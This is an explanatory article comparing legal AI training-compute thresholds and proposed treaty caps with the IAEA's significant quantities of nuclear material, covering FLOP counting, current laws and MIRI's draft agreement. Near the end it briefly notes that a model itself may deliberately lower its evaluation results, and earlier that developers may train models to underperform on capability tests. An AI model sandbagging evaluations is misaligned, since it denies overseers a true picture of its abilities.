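# Training-compute thresholds compared with fissile-material quantity limits

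## What fissile-material quantities and compute thresholds each measure

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places duties on an artificial intelligence (AI) model or the developer that trains it. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and South Korea and three American states set theirs at 10^26. Nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, have used set quantities for much longer. The best known is the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

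Writers on AI policy often compare training-compute thresholds with limits on fissile material. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, the most capable AI models have so far required very large amounts of computation, and people can measure both. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI rely heavily on this comparison. How well it holds depends on what each number measures and on the legal consequences of exceeding it. Both are easy to get wrong. Nuclear specialists have misdescribed the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, and at least one policy institute has stated a compute threshold in the wrong unit.

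### Fissile material and enrichment

A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. Isotopes are variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons, and some split more readily than others. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines "fissile" isotopes as those that neutrons of any energy can split, including slow ones. Its examples are uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241. Uranium-238 splits only when a fast neutron hits it, so the IAEA classes it as fissionable but not fissile.

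Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the word also refers to the share itself, usually measured by weight. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to less than 20% as low-enriched and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Uranium-233 forms from thorium in much the same way.

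The 20% enrichment line separates two categories of material. Highly enriched uranium, plutonium and uranium-233 are "direct use" materials, which a state could make into a nuclear explosive without enriching them further or transmuting them in a reactor. Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, along with thorium, are "indirect use" materials, which a state would have to enrich or transmute first.

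### Critical mass and the significant quantity

The critical mass is the smallest mass of a material that can sustain a chain reaction, given its shape, density and surroundings. In a smaller mass, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus. Compressing the material lowers the critical mass, and so does surrounding it with a substance that reflects neutrons back inside. Plutonium therefore has no single critical mass, because the value depends on these conditions.

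Inspectors cannot know what arrangement a would-be bomb-maker has in mind, and they work with a rougher figure. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which, in the IAEA's judgement, nobody can exclude "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device". The agency currently uses these values:

| Material | Category | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
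| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 (low-enriched, natural or depleted) | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
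| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Quantities of enriched uranium are counted in kilograms of uranium-235, not total uranium. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%. Reactor fuel enriched to 5% reaches one significant quantity at 1,500 kg. The amount of uranium that makes up a significant quantity drops from about 380 kg at 19.75% enrichment to 125 kg at 20%, although the physics hardly changes in between. Compute thresholds, like any rule with a cut-off, have the same problem.

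The significant quantity includes the material that a state would unavoidably lose while converting its stock to metal and machining it, and the IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing it with a critical mass. It is also not the minimum needed for a bomb, although some writers describe it that way. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, in an article on reactor fuel, described it in passing as roughly the material for one Nagasaki-type weapon. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects both descriptions and points out that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If a competent state can build a weapon with less than a significant quantity, it could in principle take enough for one while staying below the amount that inspectors aim to detect, which Moore calls an arguable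 "hole" in the system.

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may lawfully hold any number of significant quantities, as long as it declares them and keeps them in peaceful use. It accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether that is a few kilograms or many tonnes. Lawyers and journalists sometimes mistakenly write as if the significant quantity were a limit on what a country may own.

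The significant quantity determines how sensitive inspections must be. At a given plant, inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over an accounting period. They also want to rule out the abrupt removal of that amount during the calendar year. A series of small removals that adds up to a significant quantity also counts, and the IAEA calls this "protracted diversion".

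The timing of the checks depends on conversion times, which estimate how long a prepared state would need to turn material into finished metal components. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for material still in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal therefore need much more frequent checks than eight kilograms of plutonium in spent fuel, although each is one significant quantity.

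The significant quantity is therefore a planning value that reflects the IAEA's budget as well as an estimate of how much material a weapon requires. Moore estimates that if the IAEA halved the figure for plutonium to 4 kg, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. He describes the agency as chronically underfunded and any change to the values as politically charged.

Safeguards use a quantity called the "effective kilogram" as a legal trigger. For plutonium, it equals the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it equals the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kg of uranium at 20% makes one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2² = 1), as does 400 kg at 5%. Reactors and enrichment plants count as "facilities" regardless of quantity, and so does any other site whose operator customarily uses more than one effective kilogram. The state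 must give the IAEA design information for each facility. The effective kilogram is therefore closer in legal function to a compute threshold than the significant quantity is. However, material below one effective kilogram stays under safeguards unless the state requests an exemption and qualifies for it.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and training compute

The AI models these laws cover consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Almost all of that work is multiplication and addition on floating-point numbers, which computers store with a fixed number of digits and a movable decimal point. Each such operation is one FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses a slightly wider definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons: "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The American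 state laws also count integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the count by switching to integers. None of these definitions gives more weight to operations on longer, more precise numbers.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs per second. A cluster that sustains 10^19 FLOP/s will reach 10^26 FLOP after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster ten times as fast will reach the same total in less than twelve days, and both training runs count the same under the law.

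People confuse the total number of operations with the number per second because the abbreviations, "FLOPs" and "FLOPS", are so similar. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, describes the Korean threshold, which is a total, as a capability of 10^26 operations per second. No existing machine approaches that speed, and one that did reach it would finish training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest openly published models of 2024, in less than half a second.

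For language models there is a simple way to estimate the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counted again each time the model passes over them. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The program then works backwards through the model to calculate how changes in the intermediate results and in the parameters would alter the error. Each of these two calculations takes another two operations per parameter, bringing the total to six for each token.

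The formula omits some of the arithmetic, notably the comparisons a model makes between tokens in a long text. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N should be the number of parameters used per token. For models of conventional design, the formula is close enough for most purposes.

Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because Meta, its developer, published the inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

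6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the total Meta gave for the initial training. That total is almost four times the European threshold and well under half of the Korean and American one. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

Lawmakers also found compute convenient because a developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts, so it can use the formula to work out in advance whether it will cross a threshold. As Pinsent Masons reads the recitals of the AI Act, training takes so much planning that a provider should know before the model is finished that it will exceed the threshold. California's definition of a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to meet the state's threshold, so the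 legal status can apply before that compute has been used.

### The thresholds in law

Six instruments have so far set thresholds of general importance. One is no longer in force, and two have not yet taken effect.

| Instrument | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | In force |
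| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports on new models; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
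| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in New York; for large developers, a published framework and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
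| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, together with other tests | A risk-management plan, user protection and reports to the government | In force since 22 January 2026 |

The European figure creates only a presumption, which a provider may contest. Under Article 51, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model falls into the higher class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider contesting the presumption has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, on its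 own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Both routes into the class remain in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* copies from the EU's official database.

The compute threshold stands for a model's position relative to others. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the class covers the most advanced models at a given time, along with any that have an equivalent impact, and that its membership may change as the technology and society's adaptation to it advance. It presents 10^25 operations as an initial way of capturing those models. It does not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 operations the way a lump of plutonium becomes critical at a certain mass.

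The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American law with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The order was unusual in setting a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This made it more like the IAEA's table, which lists different amounts for different materials, than any compute law since. The order also set a threshold for computing speed, requiring owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report them. A cluster running at that speed could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

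The order lapsed, but its main number is still in use. Illinois adopted a threshold that mirrors it, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and South Korean officials considered the American figure when they set their own threshold.

California was the first state to legislate. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures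 Act* use the same wording.

All three states apply a compute test and then a revenue test. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as the safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhauled version, which follows California closely, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The first version defined large developers partly by their spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million. It also covered smaller models into which a developer had distilled a frontier model's abilities, if the developer spent at least $5 million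 on doing so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law contains neither test and relies on compute and revenue instead.

Illinois went further than California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights the annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Illinois requires the disclosure statement from January 2027, and the published framework and first audits from January 2028.

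South Korea's science ministry has set its threshold by decree at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), and operators of systems that reach it may have to run a risk-management plan over the system's whole life cycle. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says a system above the threshold is covered only if it also uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

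Few developers are affected so far. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, estimates that a handful of models exceed 10^26 training operations and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

None of the thresholds in the table prohibits training a larger model. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, since a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to build or run a frontier model there, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Calling these thresholds "limits" is therefore imprecise, as it is for the significant quantity.

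Falling below the number has different legal effects in the two systems. A developer whose model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under California's SB 53 for that model, because the law applies only above 10^26. A state that holds 7 kg of plutonium under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which is less than one significant quantity, must still declare it and open it to inspection. The compute threshold determines which developers the rules cover, whereas safeguards cover nearly every state from the start, and the significant quantity sets how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect. An exact counterpart in AI would be the size of secret training run that an inspectorate committed to detecting, and no law has yet set one.

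### The questions on which the comparison turns

The significant quantity includes allowances and compromises, but it is based on the critical mass, which depends on how neutrons behave in a given piece of metal. Legislators based the compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations on which models were the most advanced, and the evidence linking those totals to any particular danger comes from experience with the models developers have trained so far.

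The IAEA listed 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium in its first safeguards glossary, in 1980, and its inspectors still use those values. California's lawmakers did not expect their threshold of 10^26 operations to last that long, and in SB 53 they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027.

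An inspector can weigh and assay plutonium directly, although a large plant's measurements never match its books exactly. A finished model does not contain a record of how many operations were used to train it. An inspector would have to reconstruct the total from the developer's records, from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, if the developer has disclosed them truthfully.

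## The case for limiting compute as fissile material is limited

No current law stops a developer from training a larger model, but some researchers want an international agreement that would. They propose to treat computation roughly as governments treat plutonium and enriched uranium. A state could use large amounts of it only under inspection, and nobody could use more than a fixed total to train a model. They argue that advanced AI, like a nuclear weapon, requires a scarce physical input, and that inspectors can find and count this input before anyone makes the dangerous product.

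### From an inspectorate to a ban

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, brought the idea to a wide audience. They expected that projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, would eventually need "something like an IAEA". This international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. They thought that tracking compute and energy use might make such an authority workable. They gave no figure for the threshold, but they wanted companies and open-source projects below it to be free of licences and audits.

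They did not want to stop superintelligence altogether. They wrote that doing so would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail because the technology was getting cheaper each year and more groups were working on it.

The nuclear system also denies technology to states that refuse inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes both inspection and denial for AI. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules for the largest training runs. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would let only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards import the most advanced chips. Belfield took 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expected it to rise over time, so that it would still cover only the few largest models. The treaty drafts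 of 2025 went further and set compute limits above which training would be illegal.

### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the production of enriched uranium and AI models in an appendix. Uranium producers mine ore and process it into a concentrated powder called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products have safe and harmful uses. Both also have numerical measures of quality, such as uranium's enrichment level or a chip's operations per watt.

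In this scheme chips take the place of yellowcake, but a footnote corrects this comparison. In AI, data is the material being processed. Chips process it, so they resemble centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. A data centre resembles an enrichment plant.

A kilogram of enriched uranium is a stock that someone can weigh, store or steal. A training run's total of 10^24 operations is more like the work that a hall of centrifuges has done. That work is over when the run ends, and the same chips can begin another run the next day. A treaty that limits training therefore has to monitor machines and what they are doing. Nuclear inspectors have a similar task at enrichment plants. Sastry and colleagues point out that enrichment capacity largely determines a state's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could produce enough weapons-grade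 uranium for one weapon. A country's stock of AI chips likewise determines how soon it could complete a forbidden training run.

The comparison still holds fairly well after the correction, because advanced chips are so hard to make. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting states coordinate their controls, covers dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while some steps in AI chip production depend on a single company. Chips are also harder to copy than data, algorithms and finished models, which can spread as files. The authors find the nuclear record encouraging, since few states have acquired nuclear weapons and no act of nuclear terrorism has occurred.

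Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the comparison. A capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium. Chips emit no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material. Governments built the nuclear system over decades, largely in response to crises. Anyone who obtains a finished model can skip the training, which has no obvious parallel in the spread of nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues do not derive a permitted quantity of compute from the comparison.

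### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, has proposed specific limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American and Korean one.

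A government would have to declare each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and give the coalition's technical body access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The technical body could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above the ban's threshold.

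Post-training, which is any training after a model's initial training, has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP. This cap is mainly for models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these were open-weight, so anyone can copy and run them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think a treaty could prevent large modifications to them.

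Unlike the existing laws, the MIRI draft accounts for numerical precision. It counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce the count by changing the number format.

The draft would also require parties to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At full rated speed, they take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At half that speed, which the authors assume when estimating training costs, the longer run would take four years.

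The team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but chose to limit training compute. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. But they can estimate training compute before they start, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a hard cap on computation is far easier to enforce than a worldwide limit on what unpredictable software can do, which looks almost impossible.

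Nuclear safeguards also focus on the stage before a weapon exists. A prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in little more than a week, so inspectors who waited for signs of a bomb would probably be too late. But inspectors control plutonium because they know what it can do, whereas MIRI would control compute because nobody can say in advance what a given amount of it will produce.

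Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties as precedents for a numerical cap on training compute. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the START treaty of 1991 limited American and Soviet warheads and missiles. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the two countries' underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. These examples support the case better than the comparison with uranium does, because they show that negotiators can choose a limit that marks no natural boundary. A 160-kiloton test is not physically different in kind from a 150-kiloton one, but the cap could still hinder work on larger warheads. However, a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy in any year, while 10^24 training operations produce a more capable model as methods improve.

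### A thousandfold spread

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four specify compute thresholds. The table lists those thresholds. The last column shows how long a cluster just small enough to escape regulation would take to reach the banned amount of compute, calculated by dividing that amount by the speed at which regulation of clusters begins.

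| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Licenses or monitors clusters above | Time for an unregulated cluster to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | – |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | About 320 years |
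| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | About 32 years |

The second row is less certain than the others. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, lists 10^25 as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues, when discussing thresholds, give it as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny.

The highest of the four proposed compute caps is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the IAEA's and the US Department of Energy's figures for plutonium differ only by a factor of two. All four proposals date from 2025, so much the same models and trends were available when they were written.

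The caps differ partly because they serve different purposes. MIRI set its ban below the best models of the day as a precaution. The two drafts that ban training at 10^27 require a licence from 10^25, which leaves a hundredfold range for building larger models under supervision. The counting rules also differ. Aguirre's definition in *Keep the Future Human* includes the compute used to prepare training data and, if another AI model generated that data, the computation behind that model's output. The same project would therefore count as more compute under Aguirre's rules than under MIRI's.

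Two proposals with the same ban can differ widely in what nuclear experts call breakout time, which here means how quickly someone could break the ban. *A Narrow Path* prohibits clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, and the fastest legal cluster would need about three years to reach 10^27 operations. Aguirre's limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, and a cluster at that speed would need less than four months.

MIRI's draft would ban a training run of 10^26 operations, but the same run could be licensed under two other drafts. The disagreement is about how much risk to accept for how much benefit. No measurement now available could settle that, whereas physicists can calculate how much plutonium a given weapon design needs.

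### How much compute is dangerous

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI system that can do the work of AI researchers, as MIRI's draft acknowledges. Developers can use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs, to predict how a larger model's prediction error will fall. But a lower error does not translate directly into the ability to do AI research or design a pathogen, and the curves assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

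The first answer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is that uncertainty calls for a low cap. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. If the cap is too low, the world loses some useful AI, but if it is too high, the result could be human extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction even fairly likely should consider the second error far worse and prefer a cap that is probably too low.

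This supports a low cap, but not 10^24 specifically. The same reasoning would justify 10^23, or a complete halt to training, and MIRI does not go that far because it wants to keep the benefits of safe models. It chose 10^24 by looking at models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI judged that models of this size were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense and set the ban a little below them. That is a reasonable way to choose a starting point, but it shows only where danger had not appeared with the methods of 2025, not how far away the danger is.

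A lower cap makes the permitted runs safer, but it is also harder to enforce. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars, so many more organisations could afford to violate a cap at that level than one at 10^27. It concedes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24, and that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s.

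### Freezing the methods

MIRI's second answer is to stop the dangerous amount of compute from falling. Scher and colleagues argue that AI capabilities grow through both more computation and better algorithms, so a treaty that limited only one would still let capabilities grow through the other. Their draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

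Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in one of these runs, they would have evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

The authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as necessary. Their main precedent, again nuclear, is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the act, information about making atomic weapons or fissionable material is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so whether the doctrine is constitutional remains unresolved.

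However, a leak would do less damage to nuclear secrecy than to MIRI's research ban. If a bomb design leaks, whoever obtains it still needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. A better design can reduce the quantity, but only within limits set by the physics of the chain reaction. Sastry and colleagues cite historical work showing that access to design information has often not been enough to produce a weapon. If a more efficient training method leaks, everyone who learns of it needs less compute, and no known physical limit prevents further reductions. The law would therefore have to keep the compute requirement stable in every country at once.

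Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so a research ban that only slowed progress somewhat would not be enough. If a training run of 10^24 operations is safe with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, an unmonitored run of just under 10^22 would become dangerous only if secret research made training at least a hundred times as efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues take from past trends, unrestricted research would reach that point in a little over four years. A ban that halved the pace would extend this to about eight years, and one that cut it to a tenth would extend it to about 42.

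Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own. Three secret advances of that size would more than use up the hundredfold margin. The coalition could lower its thresholds in response if it knew about them, but it would then have to look for even smaller clusters.

Enforcement would depend on watching people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. They propose interviews, checks on where former AI researchers work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and protection for whistleblowers. These measures might well expose a large secret programme, but Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people using ordinary computers to work on a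 different approach to AI would be much harder to find, and such an approach might need far less compute than current methods.

Nobody has yet estimated how far a research ban would slow the fall in required compute. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how enforcement weakens as the threshold drops but leave that estimate to future work.

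## The case for a compute threshold as a first filter

A ban at 10^24 operations has to be set at roughly the right number, because it makes every model trained with more compute illegal, harmless or not. Another group of researchers would use a compute threshold only to choose which models to examine, and would base the developer's obligations on the results. A threshold used this way can be wrong about many models and still be useful, provided the mistakes are easy to correct.

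Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this view in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in a law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) apply the view to the EU's threshold in a study also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Their views are their own, not the Commission's. Lennart Heim co-wrote all three works and the comparison with uranium by Sastry and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent support.

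### Why regulators would count operations

Training compute is related to risk only indirectly, through three inexact connections. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, as the scaling laws describe. A model with lower error usually does better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. If each connection had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

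Proponents still prefer a compute threshold as a first filter because it is much easier to use than more accurate measures. The arithmetic is simple, although researchers disagree about what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial run, called pre-training, because the scaling laws describe that run and because developers may fine-tune the same model many times afterwards. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly changes the deployed model's parameters.

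Erben and colleagues divide the preparation for a training run into steps to work out how early a developer can be sure of the total compute. Three to twelve months ahead, the developer plans its computing infrastructure and has only a vague idea of the model's size. One to three months ahead, it works out a design, and small trial runs then improve the estimate. In about the last two weeks before training, it commits its chips to a final configuration, and Erben and colleagues propose that it notify the regulator at that point. Training typically takes another two to six months, which gives the regulator time to prepare before the finished model is ready to examine.

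Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the customer's code or data.

If training methods stay the same, a developer that halves its compute to avoid the threshold gets a weaker model. A developer that wants to fail a capability test, however, might train its model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability. Heim and Koessler treat better training methods as ordinary progress, not evasion. That may be fair to the developer, but a model that falls below the threshold because of better methods still escapes the regulator's notice. Pistillo and colleagues mention a more deliberate way to avoid the threshold, in which a developer trains several models below it and combines their outputs.

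A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that the final training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They assumed an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they considered optimistic in 2024.

Heim and Koessler rank compute against ten other measures, three of which appear below. They based the ranks on judgement, not measurement.

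| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training | Ease of outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

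Capability evaluations and risk estimates are better indicators of a model's danger than training compute is. But evaluators need a trained model to test, and there is too little history to estimate the risks of a new kind of model with confidence.

### A count first, then a test

Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are cheap to meet and easy to reverse, so their scheme has a second stage in which a better measure determines whether expensive or lasting duties apply.

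The developer first counts the operations used to train the model. If the total is below the threshold, the developer has no further duties under this part of the law. If it is above, the developer notifies the regulator, tests the model for dangerous abilities such as automated hacking, and assesses the risks. The developer may also have to protect the model's weights from theft straight away, because they could be stolen before testing is finished.

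The developer's further duties then depend on the test results. Regulators would set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. If the model is found to be harmless, the developer may drop the precautions it took earlier. The number of operations no longer matters at this stage, so a developer whose model was trained with 10^27 operations but has no dangerous abilities could have fewer duties than one whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 but can break into computers by itself.

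Counting training compute first saves effort, because thorough evaluations take time and specialist staff. They are also hard to do well, because evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. A slightly different prompt may bring it out, and the developer, or even the model itself, may deliberately lower the results.

The effort saved by counting compute depends on how many models exceed the threshold. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name four models above 10^25 operations, three of them based on estimated compute, and thought there might be a handful more. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. They want the threshold to select only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they advise raising the European threshold.

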